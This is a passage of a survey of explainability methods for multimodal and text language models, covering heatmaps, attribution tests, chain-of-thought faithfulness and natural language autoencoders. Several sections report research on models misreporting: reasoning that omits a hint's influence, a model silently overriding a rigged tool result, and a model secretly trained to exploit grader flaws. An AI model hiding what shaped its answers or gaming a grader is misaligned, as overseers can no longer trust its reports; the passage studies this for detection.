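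Mask optimisation explains a prediction by searching for a mask over the image. I-GOS searches for a small mask that lowers the score as much as possible when the part of the photo under it is blurred. It adjusts the mask in many small steps, using Integrated Gradients to set the direction of each one, and penalises masks that are large or ragged. Its successor, iGOS++, also rewards masks that preserve the score when the rest of the photo is blurred instead. Xing and colleagues adapted iGOS++ in 2025 to models that answer questions in sentences.

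### One map for every word

A model that writes sentences predicts each token separately, so an explanation method must produce a heatmap for each token, or at least let the reader choose which tokens a heatmap covers.

The maps for different tokens also interfere with each other. In *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied CAM to a caption in which the model had written "plate" before "fork". The map for "fork" also highlighted parts of the plate. Across many pairs of tokens, more closely related words tended to have more similar maps. In another caption, the maps for "with" and the full stop were brighter than those for the objects.

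Sometimes a model chooses a token mainly because of the earlier words. Suppose it explains its answer with "because it is a hot dog". Once it has written "hot" in a sentence about a meal, "dog" is a likely next word with or without the photo. A heatmap for "dog" will still have a brightest spot, and software usually stretches the colours so that this spot looks intense. The map would then look as convincing as one for a word that depended on the photo. Li and colleagues avoid this by scoring image regions and earlier words on one scale, which makes the explanation multi-modal.

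### Reading words out of the visual tokens

To write a word, a language model takes the list of numbers computed at the current position and compares it with a table that has one row for each vocabulary entry. The logit lens applies the same table at positions where the model is not writing anything. Applied to the visual tokens, it gives a score for how strongly each one points to a given word:

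$$a_i = [W_U z_i]_k,$$

where $z_i$ is the list of numbers at visual token $i$, $W_U$ is the table and $k$ is the row for the word. Arranged in the order of the image, the scores form a heatmap for that word.

The model never uses these scores, since it writes words only after the photo and the question. A high score for "fork" shows that the visual token carries information pointing to forks, but not that the model used that token when it wrote "fork".

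Li and colleagues' method, TAM, corrects such maps for earlier text, and Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution*, developed the correction further. Their method, ERCR, has these steps:

1. Feed the model the photo at full, three-quarter and half size, compute the logit-lens map for the word each time, and average the three maps. A fork that straddles two visual tokens at one size may fall within a single token at another.
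2. Compute such a map for every earlier text token as well.
3. Compare the 50 most likely tokens at each earlier position with the 50 most likely at the position of the word. The less the two lists agree, the more weight the earlier token gets.
4. Average the earlier tokens' maps with these weights, which gives a context map $\hat{A}$.
5. Subtract as much of the context map from the word's own map $A$ as fits it best, drop negative values and smooth out isolated specks.

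The amount to subtract follows from least squares:

$$A - \beta\hat{A}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\langle A, \hat{A}\rangle}{\langle \hat{A}, \hat{A}\rangle}.$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two maps cell by cell and adding up the products. Suppose the map for "fork" has a 4 where the fork is and a 2 where the plate is, and the context map has a 2 on the plate and zeros elsewhere. Then $\beta = 4/4 = 1$, and subtracting removes the plate and leaves the fork at 4. If the context map had its 2 on the fork instead, $\beta$ would be $8/4 = 2$, and the subtraction would remove the fork and keep the plate. That can happen when two words refer to the same thing, as "hot" and "dog" do in "hot dog". Liang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and found that, for words that name objects, the correction removed 83 percent of the brightness outside the object but also 58 percent of the brightness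 inside it.

TAM and ERCR weight the earlier words in opposite ways. TAM gives the most weight to words related to the current one, because related words such as "plate" contaminate "fork", while ERCR gives them the least, because related words may share real evidence. When both were tested at only one image size, ERCR's weighting scored 41.8 and TAM's 39.1 on the combined measure that Li and colleagues introduced.

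That measure has two parts. For words that name objects, it compares the bright region with an outline of the object and divides the area they share by the area they cover together. For function words such as "the", it records how much of the image stays dark. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either part is low. Results for the model Qwen2-VL-2B on captions of everyday photos, in percent, were:

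| Method | Overlap with the object | Image left dark for function words | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 8.2 | 92.9 | 15.1 |
| AttnLRP | 9.9 | 52.4 | 16.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 21.2 | 51.9 | 30.1 |
| TAM | 27.4 | 68.4 | 39.1 |
| ERCR | 29.4 | 91.6 | 44.5 |

ERCR also had the highest combined score on the eight other models that Liang and colleagues tested, which came from the LLaVA, Qwen2-VL and InternVL families and had 2 to 13 billion parameters. On Qwen2-VL-2B, most of its lead over TAM came from function words, and the overlap with objects improved by only two points. On InternVL2.5-8B, the overlap rose from 20 to 32 percent.

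Li and colleagues acknowledge that this measures plausibility, not faithfulness. A map that fills the outline of the fork matches what a person would mark, but the model may have recognised the fork from its prongs alone. For function words, the measure is based on the assumption that the photo should not matter, so a method could get full marks on that part by leaving the maps for those words blank.

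### Choosing regions by trial

EAGLE, which Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, introduced, does not look inside the model at all. It needs only the probabilities of the tokens to be explained, which may be one word or the whole answer. It first cuts the photo into patches of similar pixels, 64 in the finest setting they tested. Every set of patches $S$ then gets a score with two parts:

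$$F(S) = \sum_i p(y_i \mid S) + \sum_i \bigl(1 - p(y_i \mid V\setminus S)\bigr).$$

Here $V$ is the set of all patches, and $y_i$ are the chosen tokens, each predicted from the question and the words before it. The first part is high if the patches in $S$ are enough to produce the tokens. The second is high if the tokens become unlikely when those patches are removed.

Suppose "no" has a probability of 0.7 when only the sausage is visible and 0.4 when only the sausage is missing. The sausage then scores 0.7 + (1 − 0.4) = 1.3. If the figures for the napkin are 0.5 and 0.8, it scores 0.5 + (1 − 0.8) = 0.7. EAGLE scores each patch and keeps the best one. Then it scores each remaining patch together with the first, keeps the best pair, and continues until it has ranked them all. With 64 patches, it scores 2,080 sets, while an exhaustive search would consider $2^{64}$. The colours on the heatmap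 reflect how much the score changed as EAGLE added each patch.

The ranking also helps to separate the influence of the photo from that of the text. EAGLE adds the patches back in order, records the probability of a token at each stage, and sums how far it lies above its lowest point:

$$I_t = \sum_{r}\Bigl(p(y_t \mid \text{first } r \text{ patches}) - \min_j p(y_t \mid \text{first } j \text{ patches})\Bigr).$$

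If the probability hardly changes as patches of the photo return, the token depends mostly on language. Chen and colleagues prefer tracking these changes to comparing the full photo with no photo, because the probability can rise and then fall again, leaving similar values at the start and end. A token whose probability changes little may still depend on the photo indirectly. The probability of "dog" would change little after "hot", but the model may have written "hot" because of the photo.

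EAGLE can also look for the cause of a model's mistake. LLaVA-1.5 wrongly reported a snowboard in one photo, and EAGLE traced the error to a surfboard. InternVL3.5 missed a spoon that lay partly under a fork, but detected it after Chen and colleagues removed the head of the fork, which EAGLE had marked. A result like this is stronger evidence than a heatmap alone, because the researchers edited the image based on the explanation and the output changed as predicted.

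### Tracing words to video, audio and text

EAGLE infers the influence of language from how little the photo matters. *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* (Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues, 2026) measures the influence of each source directly. Its method, MALT, splits the raw score of a generated word into contributions from the video, the audio, the prompt and the words already written, plus a remainder that belongs to none of them. It keeps the attention weights from the model's run fixed and traces the score back through the layers, crediting each position the model read from. The parts add up to the original score, apart from rounding errors that averaged 0.11 percent over 74,771 tokens.

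Cascone and colleagues applied MALT to captions from nine models that process video with sound. Video contributed more than audio in all nine. Audio had a larger share in words for sounds, such as "crying", than in words for their sources, such as "baby". In MiniCPM-o 4.5, the words already written accounted for 35 percent of the score for sound words, video for 20 percent and audio for 4 percent. A heatmap over the video frames would not have shown how much the earlier words and the audio contributed.

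They also swapped the soundtracks of clips showing different events. When Qwen2.5-Omni 3B mentioned the event it could only have heard, audio contributed 5.9 points to the score of those words on average and video contributed nothing. The other five models that mentioned such events often enough to analyse also drew more on audio than on video for these words.

MALT credits the position where the model read information, which may not be where the information came from. Part of that 35 percent may be information about the video that earlier words carried forward. In six of the nine models, 38 to 88 percent of the score belonged to no source, mostly because of constants built into the network. AttnLRP agreed about as well as MALT with experiments that removed one source, but its scores for individual positions typically accounted for only 18 to 33 percent of the total, and it did not show where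 the rest went.

### Deleting and inserting regions

The deletion test removes the highest-ranked regions of the image step by step and records how quickly the output becomes less probable. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image, restores the same regions in the same order, and records how quickly the probability recovers. These are graded versions of the comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests described earlier. They use only the ranking of the regions, so two heatmaps with very different colours get the same result if they rank them in the same order.

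Li and colleagues consider such tests invalid for models that write text. Covering part of the photo may lead the model to write a different sentence without the word "fork", which leaves no probability to compare. Liang and colleagues avoid this by giving the model the altured photo together with the original words up to "fork" and measuring how probable "fork" is as the next token. This solves the problem but limits what the test can detect. "Dog" stays probable after "hot" even if the whole photo is gone, so a flat curve for that word is weak evidence about the quality of its heatmap. Chen, Guo and colleagues therefore report separate results for tokens whose probability changes clearly when the entire image is masked.

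On Qwen2-VL-2B, deleting the 30 percent of the image that ERCR ranked highest made the word about 11 times less probable on average, compared with about 9 times for TAM and 7 times for CAM. On InternVL2.5-8B, deleting the top 10 percent made the word 3.5 times less probable with ERCR and 2.9 times with TAM, but only 1.1 times with CAM. Correcting for earlier text thus seems to improve faithfulness as well as plausibility, and by a lot on some models.

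EAGLE's results look even better. The table shows its scores for explaining single words in captions by Qwen2.5-VL 7B. LLaVA-CAM is derived from Grad-CAM. The last two columns show how often the brightest point lay on the object and how long each explanation took.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Brightest point on object | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.417 | 0.477 | 14% | 24.5 |
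| iGOS++ | 0.482 | 0.348 | 60% | 53.1 |
| TAM | 0.577 | 0.317 | 41% | 4.9 |
| EAGLE | 0.811 | 0.213 | 74% | 435.6 |

The insertion and deletion columns make EAGLE look better than it is, because it chooses patches by almost the same two measures: how far they restore the probability when shown and how far they lower it when removed. EAGLE also has the highest share of brightest points on the object, which is more independent evidence because the method doesn't use the object outlines. EAGLE takes more than seven minutes per word. Its advantage over the baselines was smaller on visual question answering, which Chen and colleagues attribute to answers that depend more on reasoning and language than on the photo.

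A model can also compensate for what a test removes. When Cascone and colleagues replaced the soundtrack with silence for Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, audio's contribution to words that name sound sources fell by 0.66 points, and video's rose by 0.69. The score hardly changed, so a deletion test would have wrongly implied that the audio had not contributed to those words. Similarly, covering the sausage may lead a model to rely on the bun.

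The replacement can also have its own effects. In MiniCPM-o 4.5, using silence and black frames together as the replacement raised the typical score of the original word from 107 to 129. A drop after deletion is therefore good evidence that a region mattered under that replacement, but the absence of a drop is much weaker evidence that it didn't.

### Randomising the weights

A heatmap can locate objects well without depending on anything the model has learned. A program that traces the outlines of prominent objects would do well on many photos. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues proposed to test for this by replacing a model's trained weights with random numbers and computing the heatmap again. This erases what the model learned, so a heatmap that explains its decisions should change completely. Guided Backpropagation's heatmaps stayed much the same when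 the upper layers were random, which fits with its nearly identical pictures for cats and dogs. Wang and colleagues report that Score-CAM passes the test.

Passing the test shows only that a heatmap depends on the trained weights. The heatmap can still highlight the wrong region. The test also can't rank two methods that both pass, or show whether a word came from the photo or from the preceding text.

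Researchers have evaluated TAM, ERCR and EAGLE mainly by deletion, insertion and agreement with object outlines. Li and colleagues also ran a related control on TAM, replacing a word's map with the map for a random earlier token from the same text. The overlap with the object fell from 27.4 to 6.2 percent. TAM's maps are therefore specific to their words and do not just mark whatever is most prominent in the photo.

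## Explanations in one modality: text alone

Text-only explanations, which are missing from Dang and colleagues' table, come in three main kinds. Two are word highlights, which show feature-attribution scores on the text, and written reasons. In the newest kind, a second model describes in ordinary language the numbers inside the model being explained, at a single point in its computation.

### Highlighting words

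Researchers first applied LIME and Shapley values to language models that classify texts. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of LIME that explains a fake-news detector by showing each word's weight for or against the label "fake". TransSHAP, a method based on Shapley values, does the same for models that classify the mood of tweets.

Long answers are harder to explain because a method built to explain one token has to run again for every token of the output. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, estimate that Integrated Gradients can take more than 10 hours for an output of 5,000 tokens. Many models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and the scores tend to concentrate on that reasoning instead of the prompt. Pan and colleagues had Qwen3-8B find several facts scattered through a long text,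 and traced its correct answers with AttnLRP. The top-scoring tenth of the prompt contained 26 percent of the key input tokens when the model answered directly, but only 9 percent when it reasoned first. Their method, FlashTrace, scores a whole stretch of output in one pass and then traces the important parts of the reasoning back to the prompt.

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, explain the reasoning and the answer as one block. Their method has three steps:

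1. Take the response that the model wrote and add up the logarithms of the probabilities of its tokens.
2. Replace the prompt words under study with a marker that normally ends a text, keep the response as it was, and compute the sum again.
3. Divide the difference between the two sums among the replaced words, working backward through the network from output to input.

In symbols,

$$F(x;y) = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad F(x_1;y) - F(x_0;y) = \sum_i A_i,$$

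where $x_1$ is the original prompt, $x_0$ the prompt with the words masked, $y$ the response and $A_i$ the score of word $i$. Suppose that for "Is this a healthy meal?" and the answer "no", "healthy" scored 2, "meal" scored −0.5 and the other words scored 0. The total of 1.5 would mean that masking the question makes "no" about 4.5 times less probable, since $e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$. The negative score shows that "meal" counted against the answer, which is information that Grad-CAM discards.

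The third step follows the same idea as DeepLIFT. A gradient can give a poor estimate of the effect of a change as large as removing a word. For example, if a neuron squares its input and the input rises by 2, from 1 to 3, the output rises by 8. The gradient at 3 is 6, which gives an estimate of 12. DeltaTrace uses the slope of the straight line between the two runs, which is 4 here and gives exactly 8.

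Attention needs a further rule because it multiplies a weight by the content of a token, and masking changes both. If the weight rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and the content from 1 to 5, their product rises by 1.8. DeltaTrace multiplies the change in each quantity by the average of the other's old and new values. The change in content therefore accounts for 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 and the change in weight for 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, which add up to 1.8.

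DeltaTrace takes two forward runs and one backward pass. On Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, it needed 11.4 seconds for 16 examples together and at most 18.8 gigabytes of memory. FlashTrace needed 12.2 seconds and 21.5 gigabytes. DeltaTrace's extra memory grows in proportion to the length of the text, but the arithmetic for attention grows with the square of that length. DeltaTrace needs access to the model's internals, so customers of a closed model can't run it.

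In deletion tests, DeltaTrace did best of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks. These tests mask words with the same end-of-text marker that DeltaTrace uses as its reference, which gives it some advantage, much as deletion and insertion tests favour EAGLE. A test that is more independent of the method checks whether the top-ranked words include the evidence that a question requires. DeltaTrace selected every supporting fact for 85 percent of 48 questions that combine facts from several passages, compared with 75 percent for FlashTrace and 88 percent for the older AttnLRP. When a task asked for eight items hidden in a long text, the top tenth of DeltaTrace's ranking contained only 14 percent of the evidence, though this was still the best result of the seven methods.

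### Reasons from a second network and from the model itself

In the bird classifier of Hendricks and colleagues (2016), a separate network wrote the explanatory sentence. It received the predicted species and features of the photo. It was trained to imitate people's descriptions of bird photos and to mention enough distinctive traits for another program to identify the species from the sentence alone. As in Park and colleagues' system, the training did not check the sentence against what the classifier had used. Later systems also linked the sentence to a region of the image.

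Researchers next trained a single network to write its answer and an explanation together. Palikhe and colleagues list WT5, a text model, as an early example. Today's chatbots will justify an answer on request without special training for it.

If the reason comes after the answer, the model writes the reason with the answer already in its input. It needs to produce text that fits "no", and it could probably write an equally fluent reason for "yes" if someone had inserted that word instead. While writing the reason, the model can use some of the internal values from earlier positions, so it has some access to the computation behind its answer. However, the people who write training examples or grade outputs have no record of that computation, so they can't favor an accurate account of it over one that is merely convincing.

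A reason that comes before the answer, often called a chain of thought, is more likely to be faithful because it is part of the model's input when it writes the answer. It can still be incomplete. The token "no" also depends directly on the photo and the question, so they can influence it in ways that the text doesn't mention. The reasoning may even have no effect on the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites experiments in which the answer was settled early, according to the models' internal activity, but the models kept writing reasoning.

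### How often stated reasoning omits a cause

Researchers can measure omissions in a model's stated reasoning by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that points to a wrong option. They keep the cases in which the model switches to that option, since the hint must have influenced those answers, and check whether the reasoning mentions it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers ran such a test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* reports that they found acknowledgement rates as low as 25 percent.

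*Lie to Me* (2026) extends the test to a wider range of models with downloadable weights. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of cases when a Claude model judged the texts, and in 82.6 percent when a combination of keyword search and a smaller model did. The two judging methods disagreed most about hints that tempt a model to agree with somebody, where the gap was 43 percentage points. It is evidently hard to decide whether a passing mention of the user's opinion counts as admitting its influence. Because the models, hints and judges differed from those used in 2025, the higher rates in 2026 are only weak evidence that reasoning has become more honest.

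The difference between the reasoning and the final answer text was larger. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93 percent of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. For Step-3.5-Flash the figures were 97.8 and 3 percent, and for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale 97.8 and 5.3 percent. A user who sees only the answer, including any short justification in it, would almost never learn about the hint.

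### Editing the photo to test the reason

Hint tests reveal causes that a reason leaves out. A reason can also name things that had no influence, and Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, developed an automatic test for that:

1. The model answers a question about a photo. In the same conversation, it then gives a reason in five or six sentences, based on the most important visual feature.
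2. A language model picks out the visual concepts in the reason and writes an instruction for changing each one.
3. An image editor carries out the instruction and leaves the rest of the photo as it was.
4. The model gets the edited photo with the original question. A language model acting as judge gives one mark if the new answer fits the edit, and another if the new reason reflects it.

Both marks are 0 or 1. The score of a reason that names $k$ concepts is

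$$\mathrm{CCS} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{PCS}_i \cdot \mathrm{NCC}_i,$$

where PCS is the mark for the answer and NCC the mark for the reason. A concept counts only if the model earns both. Suppose the model calls the hot dog unhealthy because of the sausage, and the editor swaps the sausage for a carrot. If the model still says "no" and still mentions processed meat, it scores 0. If it says "yes, it is mostly vegetables", it scores 1.

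Ding and colleagues ran the test on 120 hand-picked examples from OK-VQA, a set of questions about photos that require outside knowledge. One of the edits turned a yellow traffic light green. The averages for five models were:

| Model | Answer fits the edit | Reason reflects the edit | Both (with 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 0.599 | 0.503 | 0.435 ± 0.116 |
| Pixtral 12B | 0.605 | 0.622 | 0.504 ± 0.092 |
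| InternVL3 14B | 0.604 | 0.652 | 0.556 ± 0.040 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 7B | 0.658 | 0.626 | 0.559 ± 0.036 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.712 | 0.743 | 0.674 ± 0.042 |

Even the best model failed at least one part about a third of the time. When Gemini's answer fitted the edit, its reason did too in about 95 percent of cases (0.674 out of 0.712). For Llama, the share was about 73 percent.

The answers column is the better evidence about faithfulness, because a model can earn the mark for the reason by describing the new photo correctly, which takes no insight into its own computation.

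The scores depend heavily on the judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.674 when Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the concepts and did the judging. Its score fell to 0.555 when Qwen3-235B did both, about the same as the table shows for Qwen 2.5 VL. Changing the image editor moved the score by no more than 0.03. Ding and colleagues tried Qwen3-235B as the judge only for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it is unclear whether that model would still lead if Qwen3-235B judged the others too.

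A failed test also doesn't prove that a reason was unfaithful. In one of the sample edits in Ding and colleagues' instructions, the model had identified a man as a firefighter from his protective gear and his hose. The edit replaces the hose with a cello and the man with a woman, although the instructions call for a single change. It doesn't mention the gear, so "firefighter" would still be a sensible answer. The model may have relied on the hose and the gear together, as it may rely on both the sausage and the bun. A model can also pass the test with a reason that omits something important, since the test changes only the concepts named in the reason.

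### More formal reasons

Free text is difficult to check because it is vague. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) examined whether models can give reasons in stricter forms. They showed four multimodal models labelled photos from two to four classes, such as dog breeds, flowers or textures, with one or five photos per class, and had them classify a new photo. One of the five conditions was a baseline with no explanation. In the strictest, the model had to write axioms in a description logic, a formal language for defining classes. For a photo of a hot dog, one axiom might be that anything with a sausage in a split bun is a hot dog, and another that this photo shows a sausage in a split bun. A program could then check whether the conclusion follows.

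Over 2,080 runs, the accuracy and the average quality scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, were:

| What the model wrote | Correct class | Covers what the photo shows | Separates the class from the others | Logically coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class only | 93.8% | – | – | – |
| Short free-text reason | 93.6% | 3.62 | 3.69 | 4.84 |
| List of visual features | 93.1% | 3.62 | 3.62 | 4.89 |
| Features with if-then rules | 92.3% | 3.70 | 3.91 | 4.72 |
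| Description-logic axioms | 90.1% | 2.31 | 3.10 | 2.97 |

Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues conclude that explaining is harder than predicting alone, but most of the drop in accuracy comes from one model. Qwen3 VL 8B fell from 95.1 to 83.0 percent, while the other three fell by less than one point on average. Asking for a short free-text reason barely reduced accuracy, and two of the models did slightly better with one.

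The quality scores support the conclusion more clearly. The axioms contained few false statements about the photo but often left out the features that distinguish one class from another, so the models had apparently learned to imitate the style of formal logic better than they had learned to use it.

These scores came from a language model, GPT-5 thinking mini, and on six of nine criteria they agreed fairly well with the scores of three researchers who rated 192 cases. The criterion most consistently related to accuracy was whether the reason named features that separate the class from the alternatives. None of the nine criteria compares the text with the model's computation, so a high score is evidence of plausibility. A formal proof that a photo shows a hot dog can be valid even if the model recognised the hot dog in some other way.

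### Putting an internal state into words

Another approach is to leave the model's own account aside and translate its internal state. At each layer, a language model computes a list of numbers for every token, called an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained pairs of models at Anthropic to put activations into words. One model, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of a few short passages. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt version:

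$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\bigr\rVert^2, \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h),$$

where $h$ is the activation, AV the verbalizer, $z$ its description and AR the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, in which descriptions that lead to a smaller error earn a higher reward.

This formula doesn't require descriptions to be readable or true. Some early runs produced garbled text that the reconstructor could still use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the source texts, and penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from that style. They report the share of the variation between activations that the reconstructor recovers, which is 0 if it always guesses the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. This share rose from 0.3–0.4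 after training on the summaries to 0.6–0.8 at the end.

Some of the descriptions helped to explain particular outputs. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a tool for a sum whose answer is 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then fell back on that number. A separate analysis of its internal features supported this explanation.

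In another case, Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", edited the related words to match, and used the reconstructor to turn both versions of the description into activations. They then pushed the model's own activation in the direction of the difference between the two. About half the time, the model ended the next line with a word that fitted the edit, such as "mouse" or "house".

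Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran five tests in which they knew what an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation. Scores improved during training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only a little. On one classification test, Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 percent. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French hardly affected the reconstruction, which suggests that the verbalizer wasn't encoding hidden information in its choice of words.

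The descriptions also contained many false claims about the text the model had read, at a rate that stayed roughly flat throughout training. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for Opus 4.6, 64 percent of claims about the theme of a text were accurate, compared with 28 percent of claims about people or things in it and 24 percent of claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens. But they could test this advice only on claims about the text, which are easy to check. Nobody has comparable figures for claims about what the model was planning or suspected.

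False claims can remain after training because they do little harm to the reconstruction. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a pair for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, whose training started from deliberately false summaries. The finished pair recovered 0.68 of the variation, although 99.3 percent of its claims were false. A pair that started from normal summaries recovered 0.70, and training lowered its share of accurate claims from 21 to 7.6 percent. One likely reason the false start made so little difference to the reconstruction is that the false summaries still quoted the last word of the text correctly. A pair trained on only the final paragraph of each summary, which is about that last word, recovered 0.67.

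Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that no amount of such training would solve the problem. A successful reconstruction proves that the description contains enough information to identify the activation, but a description can do that and still be wrong about what the activation does. They compare this to stated reasoning, where training also produces text that accompanies a process and that readers take for a report on it. The couplet experiment partly answers their objection, because editing the description changed the output as expected. But as they say of a similar experiment, this shows a causal connection and leaves open whether the state was a plan, a belief or just a bias towards certain words. In its public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic promises to turn "Claude's thoughts into text", which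 is more than these results support. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) introduces a training method meant to reduce the errors and lists several possible causes, including the verbalizer's tendency to fill gaps with plausible text.

The method is a borderline case of whole-model explanation because each pair reads a single layer. An activation from that layer may contain information that the model never uses for its answer, and may lack information from other layers. The choice of layer can determine what an investigation finds. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had secretly trained to exploit known flaws in the program that graded its answers. Descriptions from just before the middle of the network mentioned those flaws as the common cause of the model's odd behaviour. Descriptions from two-thirds of the way through named individual habits, such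 as adding chocolate to recipes, but not what connected them.

Reading every layer at every token would take a great deal of compute. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens, even at one layer. Someone therefore has to choose which activations to read. If the user chooses, the explanation becomes interactive. A related tool, the activation oracle, also lets the user ask questions about the activation.

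## Explanations that score image regions and words together

For models that answer questions about photos, some methods score image regions and words in one procedure and show both to the reader. A heatmap or highlighted words alone would cover only one of the two inputs. These scores don't show whether a region and a word had to occur together to produce the answer, so other methods measure joint effects directly.

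### Following attention through the layers

*Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) introduced a method for explaining transformers, and later work still uses it as a baseline. Transformers are networks made of layers in which each token draws information from other tokens. VisualBERT, for example, puts words and image regions into one sequence, where all of them can draw on each other. LXMERT, which is often used for VQA, processes words and regions separately and exchanges information between them in extra layers.

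A token can receive a large attention weight without affecting the answer. Chefer and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by the gradient of the answer's score with respect to it. They set negative products to zero and average over the layer's heads, which are parallel sets of attention weights:

$$\bar{A} = \mathbb{E}_h\bigl[(\nabla A \odot A)^+\bigr].$$

Here $A$ is the table of attention weights in one head, $\nabla A$ holds the gradients, and $\odot$ multiplies the two cell by cell. Suppose two heads both put a weight of 0.6 on "healthy", with gradients of 2 and −1. The products are 1.2 and −0.6. Setting the negative product to 0 and averaging the two gives 0.6.

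The method keeps four relevance tables. $R^{tt}$ records how much each word position depends on each original word, $R^{ii}$ does the same for image regions, $R^{ti}$ records how much words depend on regions, and $R^{it}$ how much regions depend on words. At the start every token depends only on itself, so $R^{tt}$ and $R^{ii}$ have ones on the diagonal and all other entries are zero. Each layer then adds to the tables. If tokens of modality $s$ draw on each other, and $q$ is the other modality, the updates are

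$$R^{ss} \leftarrow R^{ss} + \bar{A}R^{ss}, \qquad R^{sq} \leftarrow R^{sq} + \bar{A}R^{sq}.$$

If tokens of $s$ draw on tokens of $q$, they are

$$R^{sq} \leftarrow R^{sq} + (\bar{R}^{ss})^{\top}\bar{A}\,\bar{R}^{qq}, \qquad R^{ss} \leftarrow R^{ss} + \bar{A}R^{qs}.$$

The bar over $R$ marks a rescaled table. Multiplying by gradients tends to make the accumulated relevance small, so the method rescales each row of it to sum to 1, then adds back the ones on the diagonal. This gives a token's context as much weight as the token itself.

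The multiplications also give credit to inputs that the model uses indirectly. Suppose that in a single-sequence model, "healthy" draws on the sausage in the first layer with an adjusted weight of 0.4. In the second layer, the classification token, an extra token from which the model computes its answer, draws on "healthy" with a weight of 0.5, but it never draws on the sausage directly. After the first layer, the row for "healthy" has a 1 for itself and 0.4 for the sausage. The second layer adds half of that row to the classification token's row, which gives 0.5 for "healthy" and 0.2 for the sausage.

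The final row of the classification token contains the explanation. The question's words appear in stronger or weaker shades of red, and the photo next to them shows relevant regions bright and the rest faded.

Chefer and colleagues tested the scores on 10,000 questions by removing words or regions and tracking the model's accuracy. LXMERT's accuracy held up well even after they removed more than 80 percent of the regions, starting with the lowest-scoring, but dropped steeply when they started with the highest-scoring. An earlier method from the same group did about as well in the tests on words. Accuracy never fell to zero, even with the whole image removed, because the models could answer some questions from the words alone.

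In LXMERT, the word scores come from $R^{tt}$ and the region scores from $R^{ti}$, so the two sets of colours may not be on the same scale. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) addresses this with VTRACE, a scoring method for current models. VTRACE measures how much less probable the response becomes when padding replaces the image, the text or both. It uses these drops to compute a Shapley value for each modality, then rescales the image scores so that the image and text totals have the same ratio as the two Shapley values.

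Scoring image regions and words on a common scale lets the reader compare the photo with the question, but doesn't show how the two work together. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) argues that attention and gradient maps in general share this limitation, because they mainly show where a model attends, not whether a region and a word support each other or could substitute for each other.

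### One pair of scores, three different models

A small example shows how much two scores can hide. Three models give the answer "no" with a probability of 0.9 when they have both the photo and the question, and 0.1 when they have neither. They differ in what happens when one input is missing:

| Model | Neither | Image only | Text only | Both | Shapley value, image | Shapley value, text | Joint effect |
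|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.45 | −0.3 |

Two inputs can be added in only two orders, and the Shapley value averages an input's contribution over both. In model A, adding the image first raises the output by 0.1, and adding it after the text raises it by 0.6, so the image's Shapley value is 0.35. In model B, the image adds 0.35 in either order. An explanation made of Shapley values would be identical for all three models, even though covering the photo lowers the probability of "no" to 0.3 in A, 0.55 in B and 0.7 in C.

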